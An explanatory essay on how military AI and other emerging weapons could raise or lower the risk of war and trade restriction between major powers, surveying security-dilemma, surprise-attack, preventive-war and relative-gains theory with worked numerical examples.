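# How military use of AI and other new technologies could unsettle the rules of force and trade between major powers

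## The claim, its terms and the evidence that could test it

The term "emerging military technologies" commonly covers artificial intelligence (AI), autonomous and remotely piloted vehicles, cyber weapons, hypersonic missiles, and new kinds of satellites and sensors, which the larger armed forces have begun to field or expect to field soon. Many scholars of international security think these technologies make relations between major powers more dangerous. The full claim is that as the United States, China, Russia and their peers turn such technologies into weapons, they become more likely to fight one another, by design or by accident, and more likely to restrict trade with one another. Other scholars think the danger is exaggerated, and some of the technologies may even make war less likely.

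The claim is really a chain of smaller ones, and any of them could turn out false:

1. Armed forces adopt the technology: they buy it, train with it and plan around it.
2. Adoption changes what rivals can do, or what they fear.
3. Those changes make war more likely.
4. The same changes lead governments to restrict trade with their rivals.
5. Trade restrictions deepen the hostility, which makes war likelier still.

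Horowitz (2018) argues in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* that the effect of a technology depends at least as much on how organisations use it as on its raw properties. For example, Britain had the first aircraft carrier, at the end of the First World War, but its navy saw carriers mainly as scouts for its battleships. The American and Japanese navies used them as floating airfields and so changed war at sea.

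A military system can also cause fear even if it works poorly, so evidence of poor performance does not show that it is harmless. Chyba (2020), in *New Technologies & Strategic Stability*, considers a swarm of satellites that could track Russian and Chinese nuclear missiles as they move by road, using AI to read the images. Decoys, tunnels and jamming might well defeat it, but Chyba thinks it would probably still be destabilising because both governments would have to plan for the chance that it worked.

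It is harder to show that fear leads to war. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Trinkunas and Lin, 2026) introduces a set of essays whose contributors are, on the whole, pessimistic about the short and medium term. It also notes that the fighting in Ukraine since 2022 has involved cyber weapons, military satellites and hypersonic missiles, none of which has so far contributed to nuclear escalation. On AI and nuclear weapons, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) finds logical arguments on both sides and no empirical evidence that could decide between them.

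The links involving trade need separate evidence. A government may restrict trade with a rival for reasons unrelated to weapons, and a restriction might conceivably lower the risk of war if it left the rival less able to fight.

### Two senses of "rules of engagement"

In the strict sense, rules of engagement are a military's orders on when and how its forces may use force. The classic example is the order an American officer supposedly gave at Bunker Hill in 1775 to hold fire until his men could see the whites of the enemy's eyes. *Rules of Engagement*, a chapter in a law-of-war textbook, uses this example to show that such rules are military directives, not law, although lawyers help write them.

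Modern rules of engagement leave a good deal to judgement. *Rules of Engagement* (2020), a chapter in a handbook for military lawyers, summarises the American standing rules. Under these, a commander always has the right and the duty to defend the unit against a hostile act or "demonstrated hostile intent". Hostile intent includes the threat of imminent force, and "imminent" does not necessarily mean immediate. Someone on the spot has to decide whether an approaching aircraft shows hostile intent, and sensors and software increasingly shape what that person sees.

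People also use the phrase loosely to mean the shared expectations about what each side may do without provoking war. "Rules between rivals" is a clearer name for these expectations. For example, the United States and its allies sent Ukraine increasingly advanced weapons, gradually testing Russia's limits, which no treaty defined.

The two senses overlap in practice. The American handbook lists as one purpose of the orders keeping US forces from triggering "undesired escalation", for instance by forcing a potential opponent to act in self-defence. A drone raises a question in each sense, namely whether a pilot may shoot it down and whether its owner will treat the loss as an attack.

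### What the technologies do

Cyber weapons are software for breaking into an opponent's computers to disrupt or destroy something. Stuxnet, a virus that came to light in 2010 and many attribute to the United States and Israel, sabotaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme. The victim of an intrusion often cannot tell its purpose. Chyba notes that an intruder in a military command network may be spying, trying to hamper conventional forces, or preparing a first strike on nuclear forces.

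Hypersonic missiles travel at more than five times the speed of sound. One type, the glide vehicle, rides a rocket into the upper atmosphere and then manoeuvres as it glides to its target. The manoeuvring matters more than the speed, because it can keep the defender from knowing the target until the last few minutes. Warheads from ordinary intercontinental missiles already re-enter the atmosphere at up to 24 times the speed of sound, and one launched from a submarine 4,000 kilometres away arrives in about fourteen minutes.

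Satellites warn of missile launches, carry communications and photograph the ground. By 2020 the company Planet Labs had more than three hundred small satellites in orbit, which together photographed all of the Earth's land every day. China launched an anti-satellite weapon in 2007, and India did so in 2019. A country that loses satellites in a war may lose its warning of nuclear attack as well as its view of the battlefield.

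Drones can be remotely piloted or autonomous, and the two are easy to confuse. A human operates a remotely piloted drone from a distance, while an autonomous drone works out its own steps towards a goal within limits its programmers have set.

AI differs in kind from the other technologies on the list because it can be a component of all of them. In his 2018 article, Horowitz compares it to electricity or the internal combustion engine. He says militaries can use it to steer vehicles without a human operator, interpret information such as drone video, and help commanders manage a battle. *Engines of power*, a study of electricity and AI in military history, identifies such general-purpose technologies by three features: they are pervasive, have room for continual improvement, and combine strongly with other technologies.

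This makes AI hard for rivals to monitor. A country developing defences against long-range missiles has to test them, and other major powers can see the tests, but a secret advance in AI may stay unknown until somebody uses it, and possibly afterwards. Chyba expects governments in that position to assume the worst about each other, and he finds it hard to imagine any workable inspection scheme.

### Stability, escalation and advice from machines

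Strategic stability exists when nuclear-armed rivals see no advantage in striking first, even in a crisis. It depends heavily on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after suffering a nuclear attack. Submarines and road-mobile missiles help provide this capability because an attacker cannot be confident of finding them all.

The same technology can help or harm stability depending on where a country puts it. During the Cold War both superpowers learned to fit several warheads to one missile. Putting such a missile in a fixed silo gives an enemy a reason to attack first, because it can hope to destroy many warheads with one or two of its own. Putting it on a submarine that nobody can find removes that reason, though the missile may still add to the other side's fear of being struck first. Chyba's definition of stability also includes the absence of incentives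 for an arms race, meaning a rapid build-up in which each rival responds to the other. A weapon could therefore reduce the incentive to strike first while increasing the incentive for an arms race, or the reverse.

Escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict. *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2025), by Chernavskikh and Palayer for the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, distinguishes three kinds. Escalation is deliberate when a state intends it, inadvertent when a state's deliberate act crosses a line the state did not see, and accidental when nobody in authority intended the act, as when a technical fault launches a missile.

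Inadvertent escalation is the least intuitive kind. James Acton, a nuclear-policy scholar, has warned that in a war with the United States, China might attack American early-warning satellites so that its non-nuclear missiles could get past American defences. Because the same satellites watch for nuclear attack, American leaders might conclude that China was blinding them before a nuclear strike, and respond as if one were coming. This could happen without a malfunction or a disobedient officer.

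Much of the concern about AI is about decision-support systems, software that sorts information and suggests options or targets to a human who decides. The SIPRI paper distinguishes systems that describe a situation, systems that predict what will happen next and systems that recommend a course of action. Even a system that only describes can nudge its user towards an escalatory reading of the situation by what it shows and how.

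Automation bias is relying on a machine's advice more than its accuracy warrants, and algorithm aversion is relying on it less than its accuracy warrants. *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems* (2026), a Texas National Security Review interview with Horowitz, discusses both. Horowitz expects users to overrate a new tool while they are excited about it and then, in some cases, to underrate it after it has improved. Training can help, but an officer who understands how a system works may still have no time to check its answer before acting.

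Most discussion of military AI is about how to fight a war already under way, especially choosing targets. In *Computer says, "war"*, Erskine and Miller (2026) ask instead how AI could enter the decision to start a war. They consider both automated self-defence, such as a programmed response to a cyberattack, and decision-support systems that advise political leaders. Evidence about how well a targeting tool works is only indirectly relevant to either.

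### Security restrictions and protectionism

A dual-use technology has both civilian and military uses. For software, sorting holiday photographs is much the same task as finding vehicles in drone footage. The suppliers also overlap. Erskine and Miller record that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI made agreements in late 2024 that brought their AI models into American defence work, and that Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons in February 2025. This overlap makes it difficult for a government to keep military AI from a rival, because there is no separate military product to withhold.

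The usual instrument is an export control, a legal limit on selling specified goods, software or services abroad, which governments mostly enforce through licences. The best-known current example is the American limits on selling advanced chips to China. Such controls aim to keep a rival from gaining military power. Protectionism restricts trade to shelter domestic producers. A tariff meant to keep a steel mill open is protectionist even if the minister who imposes it cites national defence.

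Stated motives are weak evidence, and one measure can serve both security and protectionist aims, so it helps to look at who loses business. An export ban takes customers away from the restricting country's own firms, which makes it difficult to explain as a favour to them. A ban on imports from a rival usually gives domestic firms a larger share of the market whatever its purpose, so it is much weaker evidence of whether fear of the rival's weapons lay behind it.

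### Why no single kind of evidence settles the matter

Wars between major powers are far too rare to test the claim by comparing how often they break out between pairs that have the new weapons and pairs that don't. Major powers last fought each other on a large scale in Korea, in a war that ended in 1953.

Even the record of all wars between states does not settle whether large wars have become rarer. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, analyses 95 wars between 1823 and 2003, each with at least 1,000 battle deaths. He calls the deadliest quarter, those with 26,625 battle deaths or more, large. Nineteen large wars began in 1823–1939, about one every six years, and only five in 1940–2003, about one every thirteen. To test whether chance could explain the difference, Clauset kept the real starting dates and repeatedly drew the size of each war at random from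 the historical record, as if the causes of war had never changed. About 62 per cent of these simulated histories contained a lull at least as long and as quiet as the real one. He estimates that the post-war pattern would have to continue for about another hundred years before chance became an implausible explanation by the usual statistical standard.

Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel disagree in *After the Hemoclysm*. They divide a different database, of conventional wars from 1800 to 2011, at 1950 and find that new wars began at a far lower rate afterwards. The choice of data and dividing year may explain some of the difference. But statisticians still dispute whether anything since the Second World War has altered the rate of war, so the same figures will not show the effect of a technology that armies adopted a few years ago.

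In *Explaining Rare Events in International Relations*, King and Zeng (2001) attribute the problem to method, arguing that conflict researchers have collected huge numbers of observations but few and poorly measured causes. The companion paper, *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, mentions data with more than a quarter of a million pairs of countries, only a few of them at war. King and Zeng propose keeping every war, sampling a tiny fraction of the peaceful pairs and using the resources saved to measure causes properly. This makes better use of the data on past wars but does not increase the number of wars available to study.

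The record for AI is also short. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) describes AI-supported targeting in Ukraine, Gaza and the Iran war of 2026, which make up most of the large-scale use that can be observed. AI is so new in nuclear forces that Horowitz finds it hard to make even a weak empirical claim about its effects there.

Theory cannot fully make up for missing data either. Analysing what each side wants and how their choices interact explains much of politics, but it deals poorly with rare events that are hard to foresee. Erik Gartzke's essay "War Is in the Error Term", which the website Political Violence at a Glance discusses, describes this weakness in the case of war. The practical response is to use several kinds of evidence with different weaknesses.

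| Kind of evidence | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Formal theory | Which assumptions lead to war or to trade restriction | Whether those assumptions hold, or how often |
| Historical statistics | Whether arms races and wars have tended to go together | The effect of weapons too new to appear in the data |
| Experiments with people | How a change in technology alters choices in an invented crisis | What leaders would do with real lives at stake |
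| Experiments with language models | How particular models behave when they run a simulated crisis | How a government would use such a model, or whether it would obey it |
| Observation of recent wars | What the technologies do in combat | Whether they made the war more likely in the first place |
| Reports of accidents and false alarms | How people and machines fail together, and what stopped the failure from spreading | How common such failures are, since many stay secret |
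| Trade measures | What governments restricted, when, and how rivals answered | Which of several motives was decisive |
| Arms negotiations | Which limits rivals will discuss or accept | Whether they would keep to them in a crisis |
| Comparison with earlier rivalries | Which features of the present one are new | How the present one will end |

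## Theory: how new weapons can raise or lower the risk of war

Most theories of how weapons cause war are older than the technologies now in dispute, but they still apply because they deal with things any new weapon can change, such as who gains by moving first and how long the present balance of power will last. They also show how a new weapon could make war less likely.

### The security dilemma

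The security dilemma is that a state arming for its own safety may make another state less safe and prompt it to respond. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis 1978) illustrates this with the British navy. Britain needed a fleet large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but any fleet that size could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their colonies. When Germany began building a powerful navy before the First World War, British leaders saw it as aimed at them. They often overlooked that German trade was already vulnerable to British ships.

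Jervis thinks the severity of the security dilemma depends on whether attack is easier than defence and on whether other states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. Attack is easier if it costs less to build forces that attack than forces that stop them, or if a state does better to strike with the forces it already has than to wait.

The relative cost of attack and defence matters most for arms races. Suppose fifty cents of defence offsets a dollar of forces that could attack. If one state spends an extra $100 million, its rival can restore its own security with $50 million, the first state needs only $25 million in reply, and the build-up tapers off. If offsetting a dollar takes $1.20, the rival needs $120 million, the first state needs $144 million in reply, and the spending keeps growing.

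The advantage of striking first matters most in a crisis, and Jervis's main example is 1914. Prussia's quick victories under Bismarck had persuaded most European leaders that the attacker would win fast and with few losses, so once war looked likely, their armies were under strong pressure to move first. Their navies were not, because everyone knew that mines, submarines and coastal fortifications would defeat an attack on a fleet in port. The governments and the crisis were the same in both cases, so the difference is good evidence that beliefs about weapons mattered.

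The beliefs about land war were wrong, since trenches and machine guns gave the defender an overwhelming advantage. Van Evera defends the theory but thinks the urgent problem is how to control such illusions that attack is easy. These illusions are especially likely with weapons that nobody has yet used in a major war.

Critics of the theory dispute whether a meaningful balance between offence and defence exists, a debate Blagden (2021) discusses in *When Does Competition Become Conflict?* Offensive realists also deny that a state can show peaceful intentions by its choice of weapons, since an aggressor would have reason to look peaceful too.

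Bressler, Trager and Dafoe (2024), in *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, accept that there is an offence-defence balance but dispute its effects. In their model, two states choose how much to arm and whether to attack. States do best when defence is much easier than attack and worst when attack has a moderate advantage, because they must then spend heavily to deter each other and any war that breaks out is large. When attack is very easy, war is likely but tends to be short, with small losses. The finding concerns how well off states are, so it does not contradict Jervis on the likelihood of war. It also seems a poor guide to nuclear-armed states, because even a short war between them could cause heavy losses.

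### Weapons that change sides

A technology can favour the attacker when both sides have a little of it and the defender when both have a lot. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) show this in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* with a model of an army trying to break through a front. The front has ten points, each with room for at most one unit of troops per side. To break through at a point, the attacker needs twice the defender's strength there. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its troops evenly, while the attacker masses at as few points as it can.

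If each side has one unit, the defender can put only a tenth of a unit at each point, and the formula gives 0.8 units of attackers getting through. With two units each, 1.2 get through. With four each, 0.8 get through again, and with five each, none do, because the defender can then put half a unit at every point, which is enough to stop the densest attack there is room for.

Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in the search for software flaws. An attacker wants "zero days", flaws the defender has not found. Suppose a system has ten flaws and each side finds some at random. The attacker can expect 0.9 zero days if each side finds one flaw, 2.5 if each finds five, 0.9 again if each finds nine, and none if each finds all ten. AI that makes flaws easier to find should therefore help attackers up to a point and defenders beyond it, as long as programmers don't add new flaws faster than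 defenders find them. The model treats a flaw as harmless once the defender has found it, so it overstates the security of organisations that take months to install a repair.

Missiles probably don't follow this pattern. Interceptors packed densely enough to form a wall around a ship would get in each other's way, so doubling the missiles on both sides doubles the number that hit. Defensive drones might fit the pattern, since they can hover, coordinate and fight several attackers in turn, but Garfinkel and Dafoe regard this as far from certain. They don't take a position on what this means for the risk of war. One view they mention is the political scientist James Fearon's argument that easy attack makes the outcome of a war more variable, which might deter cautious leaders from starting one.

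Nelson (2025), in *Ceci N'Est Pas Une Nuke?*, makes a more direct case for optimism. Nelson applies Jervis's two tests, whether defence has the advantage over offence and whether the two can be told apart, to cyber weapons, hypersonic gliders, armed drones and lethal autonomous weapons. Nelson concludes that all four could contribute to strategic stability, particularly if the technology spreads and arms control limits the qualities of weapons instead of their numbers.

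Cheap drones can help a weaker army hold off a stronger one, and a country with gliders that can evade missile defences may be more confident that its retaliation would get through. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* adds that accurate long-range conventional weapons give leaders a way to respond in a crisis without using nuclear ones. But these are possibilities, and much depends on whether Nelson's condition about arms control is met. That is particularly hard for AI, because an inspector cannot tell from the outside of a drone whether its software is meant for guarding a border or for attacking across it.

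### The fear of surprise attack

Two sides that both prefer peace might still fight because each fears the other will attack first. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) asked whether such fear can reinforce itself among people who calculate correctly. When a householder with a gun meets an armed burglar, for example, each may fear the other, then fear the other's fear, and so on.

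The version in Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960) uses a simple game in which each side gets 1 if neither attacks and 0 if both do. A side that attacks alone gets 0.5, and its victim gets −0.5, so peace is best for both. Schelling then adds some probability that a side will attack when it shouldn't, through madness, accident or misjudgement, and assumes that both sides know this probability.

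Suppose a side that makes no such errors faces a rival with a 0.2 chance of making one. Attacking is worth 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 and holding back is worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.7, so the side holds back. If the rival's chance of error is 0.8, attacking is worth 0.1 and holding back −0.2, so the side attacks. The rival can work this out and attacks too. The side switches from holding back to attacking when the rival's chance of error passes 0.5.

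Below the tipping point, fears about the other side's fears do not make an attack more likely, because both sides can see that neither has reason to attack. Above it, both attack at once, so fear does not spiral in either case. Schelling gets a spiral when he assumes that people shoot from nervousness instead of calculation. The householder's fear makes him more likely to shoot, the burglar notices and becomes more frightened, and the danger rises on both sides.

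A new weapon affects the risk of war by changing the payoffs. Suppose it raises the value of a successful surprise attack from 0.5 to 0.9 and raises the victim's loss to match. The tipping point then falls from 0.5 to 0.1, so a much smaller chance of error is enough to start a war. But for sides that calculate, a weapon that leaves them below the tipping point gives them no new reason to attack. This counts against the common assumption that any increase in fear makes war more likely.

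Schelling concludes that a state can gain by visibly limiting its own ability to attack by surprise, or even by paying to improve its rival's warning system. He compares this to two distrustful business partners who keep separate padlocks on a shared vault. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy him one, because otherwise they can't do business.

Schelling's model assumes that each side knows how likely the other is to attack by mistake. This is its weakest assumption when applied to military AI, because nobody knows that likelihood for a system a rival has built in secret. If both sides have to guess, and to guess at each other's guesses, the reassuring half of Schelling's result no longer follows.

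### Preventive war

A state strikes pre-emptively when an attack on it seems imminent. It starts a preventive war because it expects to be weaker later, even if its rival has no plan to attack. Expected decline is not reason enough for such a war, though leaders sometimes talk as if it were. War destroys people and property, so there should be some division of whatever is at stake that both sides prefer to fighting.

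*Rationalist explanations for war* (Fearon, 1995) argues that a settlement that both sides prefer to war exists under very broad conditions, and that essentially two things can stop rational leaders from reaching it. They may have private information about their strength or resolve and a reason to lie about it, or they may be unable to make promises the other side can believe. Secret weapons make the first problem worse. For example, a government can't easily prove it has a powerful cyber weapon, because a demonstration would help the target block it.

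Preventive war comes from the second problem, the inability to commit. Suppose two states dispute a prize worth 1 a year forever. Both value each year's return at 0.9 of the previous year's, so the whole prize is worth 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10. One state is in decline. If it fights now, it wins the entire prize with probability 0.7 and loses 1 from the fighting, so war is worth 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6.

If the declining state waits a year, its chance of winning falls to 0.3 and stays there. War would then be worth only 0.3 × 10 − 1 = 2, so its rival has no reason to leave it more than 2. At best, the declining state keeps the whole prize this year and receives a share worth 2 in total from next year on. That is worth 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8, well below the 6 it expects from fighting now, so it fights.

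Both states lose by fighting. If the rival also loses 1 from the war, the declining state gets 6 and the rival gets 2, so 2 of the original 10 is wasted. If the rival instead promised the declining state 0.65 of the prize every year, the declining state would get 6.5 and the rival 3.5, and both would do better than in a war. They fight anyway because nobody can enforce the promise, and the declining state knows that next year the rival could insist on leaving it just 0.2 a year.

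| Chance of winning now | Chance of winning later | Cost of war | Value of war now | Value of waiting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 1 | 6 | 2.8 | War |
| 0.7 | 0.66 | 1 | 6 | 6.04 | Peace |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 5 | 2 | 1 | War |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 7 | 0 | 1 | Peace |

If the declining state's chance of winning drops from 0.7 in a single step, peace holds if it stays above about 0.656. If the chance instead fell from 0.7 to 0.3 in ten yearly steps of 0.04, the rival could compensate the declining state each year out of that year's prize, and there would be no war, even though the total loss of power is the same as in a single drop to 0.3. On this reasoning, a technology that arrives gradually is much less dangerous than one that arrives in a single jump.

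Peace also holds if war costs the declining state more than 6. If the state waits, it gets only this year's 1, because a later war would be worth less than nothing to it once war costs more than 3, and it would give way without fighting. Fighting now is worth 7 minus the cost, which is less than 1 when the cost is above 6. Nuclear retaliation can easily impose such a cost. This is the main reason to doubt that a shift in AI or conventional strength would lead one nuclear power to attack another. Nuclear weapons also make decline somewhat less dangerous, since a state that can still retaliate in ten years has less to fear from a rival's lead in other arms.

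The example assumes that both sides know all the numbers, that war settles the matter for good, and that the declining state has no other way to halt its decline. It also assumes that the rival can't make a binding promise to share its later gains. In practice, a rival might hand over territory, accept inspectors or give up a weapon, any of which can make a promise harder to break. Governments are also seldom sure that they are in decline, and a state that expects to catch up has a reason to wait.

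Some disputes seem impossible to settle because the states can't divide what is at stake. Leadership in AI might seem indivisible if only one state can be first. Powell (2006) argues that such disputes are also commitment problems. Two states could in principle draw lots for a prize they can't split, and each would prefer this to a destructive war with the same odds. They don't draw lots because the loser could still fight.

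### Finding the missiles that hide

In both Schelling's game and the preventive-war example, whether a state attacks depends heavily on what it would suffer if it did. Between nuclear powers, that depends mainly on the other side's second-strike capability. The most serious worry about better sensors and AI is that they might let an attacker find the submarines and mobile missile launchers that provide this capability.

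Horowitz describes how drones could watch mobile launchers while algorithms combined their images with other intelligence fast enough to track the launchers almost in real time. At sea, a state could place sensors in narrow passages, such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, to detect submarines heading for the open ocean. Fast, accurate conventional missiles could then destroy targets that once required nuclear warheads.

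*Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* also warns that an attacker might expect its victim to hesitate to answer a non-nuclear strike with nuclear weapons, even if the strike had destroyed much of the victim's nuclear force. Retaliation would then be less certain even if enough missiles survived to carry it out.

Horowitz also gives reasons to doubt that such an attack would work. Besides finding the launchers, the attacker has to track them all at once across a large country, pass their positions to its weapons and hit them before they move, while the defender tries to hide them. Underwater drones have small batteries and can't communicate easily, and watching even a known passage would take a vast number of sensors. Better AI alone would not solve these problems.

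Simple arithmetic supports his doubts. If an attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, and the results are independent, the chance of destroying all of them is about 0.6 per cent. With a 99 per cent chance for each launcher, it is still only about 37 per cent, and a single surviving launcher might destroy a city. These figures depend heavily on the assumption of independence, however. A cyberattack that cut every launcher off from its commanders would defeat them all at once.

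So it seems unlikely that a sane government would soon feel confident enough to try a disarming strike. But well before then, a government that fears for its missiles may decide to launch on warning, which means firing before the incoming weapons land, or may lower its threshold for using nuclear weapons. Either step makes a mistake more dangerous. Ellison, Sweijs and Ghirotto, in a 2025 report for the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, similarly think that alarm about new technologies in general is often exaggerated but that the threat to second-strike capability is real.

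### Too little time to decide

Speed can cause problems even if every missile is safe. If AI and hypersonic weapons make conventional war much faster, leaders may fear that they will lose before they have had time to think. Horowitz expects this fear to make it more attractive to launch on warning or to give subordinates advance authority to use nuclear weapons (pre-delegation). He adds that people under time pressure rely more on intuition and less on deliberate reasoning, and are then more likely to leave the judgement to a machine.

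*Waltzing into uncertainty* (Zatsepina, 2026) examines systems that work as designed and still mislead. Russian doctrine treats deterrence as a continuous activity that mixes military and non-military pressure in peace and war, and Zatsepina stresses its use of ambiguity and early escalation. Western governments tend to view deterrence differently. Software built on one side's assumptions could therefore classify a Russian signal as preparation for an attack, or the reverse, and a leader with only minutes to decide would have little chance to notice the mistake.

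The best reply is that automation can also give leaders more time to decide, for example by recognising a missile launch sooner. Horowitz also points out that war plans already allow for rapid conventional defeat, so the problem is less new than it sounds. Zatsepina concedes that AI could help in such ways but believes that the benefits require transparent algorithms, agreed procedures and mutual trust. That is true of some benefits, such as joint verification of treaties, but it seems less true of a better warning system, which helps its owner avoid a mistake whether or not anyone else trusts it.

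Nobody has good data to train such a system on, though, because there has never been a nuclear missile attack. Its designers would have to use simulations. If commanders trusted the result too much, they might remove the people who can overrule it. In 1983, a Soviet officer overruled a warning of American missiles because he judged it to be a malfunction.

Schelling argues that the danger itself may keep the peace. If a crisis carries some risk of a nuclear war that neither side intends, a state that starts a crisis has to accept that risk. The threat of war is then believable even if no leader would deliberately start one, because leaders don't fully control whether a crisis escalates. By this logic, faster weapons could make governments more careful about starting crises but make the crises that do occur more dangerous. Whether the total risk rises or falls depends on which effect is larger,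 and theory can't settle that.

### Confidence and the use of AI in nuclear forces

Horowitz tries to identify when the dangers will outweigh the benefits. His central claim is that the more confident a nuclear-armed state is in its second-strike capability, the less likely it is to use AI in dangerous ways. A state that is sure it can retaliate gains little from a faster but less reliable warning system, but one that fears losing its leaders and missiles in the first few minutes might accept the risk of error to be able to respond at all.

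The Soviet Union's Perimeter system is an example of what such a state might build. Accounts differ about how it worked and whether it was ever fully in service. In most accounts, Perimeter would pass authority to launch to local commanders if it detected a nuclear attack and got no answer from the General Staff. An automatic threat might also seem more credible to an enemy, and researchers have begun to test this idea in experiments.

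Horowitz combines this claim with the cycle of over-trust and under-trust that he expects with many new tools. He thinks the risk to strategic stability is greatest while users over-trust the machine and miss its errors. Under-trust is also dangerous, because people may ignore a system that could have exposed a false alarm. The cycle ends in calibration, when experience has brought users' trust into line with the system's performance.

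His example of under-trust is the American Civil War, in which Union generals preferred familiar muzzle-loading rifles when faster breech-loading ones were ready for use. Not every technology goes through the cycle, and he notes that slightly too much distrust of a system that detects missile attacks may be useful. An accident could also move a military from calibrated trust back to distrust.

This would explain why experts disagree about AI and stability, since pessimists and optimists could both be right at different times. It also suggests that the most dangerous period is when the technology is good enough for armed forces to adopt but not yet reliable. Very slow progress would be safer because nobody would deploy the systems, and very fast progress might be too because they would soon become reliable.

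The evidence so far fits the theory but is a weak test of it. The United States, which has good reason to trust its submarines, promised in its 2022 nuclear policy review to keep a human "in the loop" for decisions on nuclear use. Russia has announced an uncrewed nuclear-armed torpedo, Poseidon, though people dispute how close it is to service. Horowitz links Russia's interest in such weapons to its conventional weakness, which makes it rely more on nuclear arms. But he also argues that autocrats may favour automation because they distrust their own officers. Both explanations fit Russia, so its case can't be used to tell them apart. The same is true of North Korea, which he names as another state that might find automation tempting.

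If Horowitz is right, states have a selfish reason not to threaten their rivals' nuclear forces. An American programme that made Chinese submarines easier to find might push China towards automated warning and response, which could start a war by mistake. Schelling's advice about the padlocks is similar.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The most extreme shift in power would come if one state built an AI so capable that its rivals could no longer resist it. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the website LessWrong, applies Fearon's reasoning to this possibility and finds a significant risk of war before the AI is ready, mainly because of the commitment problem. To see why, suppose the declining state in the preventive-war example expects its chance of winning to fall to zero. Waiting is then worth only 1. If war costs 1, fighting now is worth more whenever the chance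 of winning is above 0.2, so a state might attack even though it would probably lose.

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed a form of deterrence they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how rivals would meet any state's aggressive bid for AI dominance with preventive sabotage. They might, for example, corrupt the software that trains the AI or damage the data centre where it runs. A state that expected this would have little reason to make the bid, so the threat alone might be enough to deter it.

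Sabotage has some appeal because, if it worked, it would preserve the balance of power without the declining state having to go to war. The threat of sabotage could also deter without being certain, as the risk of unintended war does in Schelling's account. A government might not start an enormously expensive project if it had a fair chance of losing it.

Critics doubt the comparison with nuclear deterrence. Nuclear retaliation follows an attack that nobody could miss, but sabotage has to happen before the AI is finished, so rivals must notice the bid in time. Fujimoto and Benz are not writing against the proposal, but they give reasons for doubt. Inspectors under a Cold War treaty could tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one by measuring neutrons, but AI has no equivalent test that experts would all accept. Private companies also do most AI work, and small laboratories can make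 progress. A rival might easily miss a real bid, or mistake an ordinary commercial project for one and sabotage it.

It is also unclear where a bid for dominance begins. Nuclear powers can usually agree on what counts as a nuclear attack, but AI improves in many small steps, none of which obviously justifies sabotage. A government might act too late if it waited for clear proof, but if it acted early it might have to do so repeatedly.

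A cyberattack might do only temporary damage, while a missile strike on a data centre would be an act of war against a state that could well have nuclear weapons to retaliate with. The threat is most credible when the attack would be mild, but that is also when it is least likely to stop a determined government.

The proposal also creates a security dilemma, because it works only while each side's AI projects remain vulnerable. A company might bury its data centre or tighten its computer security just to keep out thieves, but a rival relying on sabotage could see those precautions as preparation for a bid, and as a reason to strike before they were complete.

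## Theory: how military uses of technology turn trade into a security question

A government that fears a rival's progress in AI has milder options than sabotage or war, the most obvious being to stop selling the rival what it needs. This is tempting when technology is dual-use, because ordinary trade can strengthen a foreign army without the seller intending it or even knowing. *Trade Policy in the Shadow of Conflict* (Alekseev and Lin, 2025) gives the example of computer-controlled machine tools, which make parts for both golf clubs and Russia's Iskander missiles. Rare-earth magnets from Chengdu are used in both Tesla car seats and the radar of the American F-35 fighter.

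The categories of goods that European Union customs flagged as dual-use in 2018 made up 36.3 per cent of world trade. Most of that trade is civilian, and many items in a flagged category could never go into a weapon. But a government that tried to block everything with a conceivable military use would block a large part of world trade, so it has to decide which sales are worth giving up.

### Relative gains

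The usual argument for trade is that both sides gain. Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation*, objected that states also care who gains more, because a partner may become an enemy. In his formula, a state values trade at its own gain minus k times the amount by which its partner gains more, where k is how much the state minds the gap.

Suppose trade gives one state 3 and its rival 5. The gap is 2, so the first state values the trade at 3 − 2k, where k is the weight it puts on the gap. If k is 0.5, the trade is worth 2 and continues. If k exceeds 1.5, the value is negative and the state stops trading, even though it gives up a gain of 3.

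Military usefulness raises k, the security a state expects to lose for each unit by which its rival gains more from trade than it does. Suppose the state gains 3 from a trade and its rival gains 5, a gap of 2, and the state expects to lose 3 in security for every unit of that gap that reaches the rival's armed forces. If the two trade furniture and a tenth of the gap reaches the armed forces, k is 0.3 and the trade is worth 3 − 0.3 × 2 = 2.4 to the state. If they trade drone parts and 60 per cent of the gap reaches the armed forces, k is 1.8 and the trade is worth 3 − 1.8 × 2 = −0.6.

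The speed at which gains from trade become military power also matters. According to the MIT Security Studies Program's *The Paradox of Wartime Commerce*, governments may keep trading goods with an enemy if they expect the war to end before the enemy can turn those goods into military strength. Britain expected a short war in 1914 and at first let its firms sell Germany cotton, jute and steel. In a rivalry that could last decades, almost any gain has time to become military power. Advanced chips raise k even in a short rivalry, because a chip bought for a civilian data centre can run military software without alteration.

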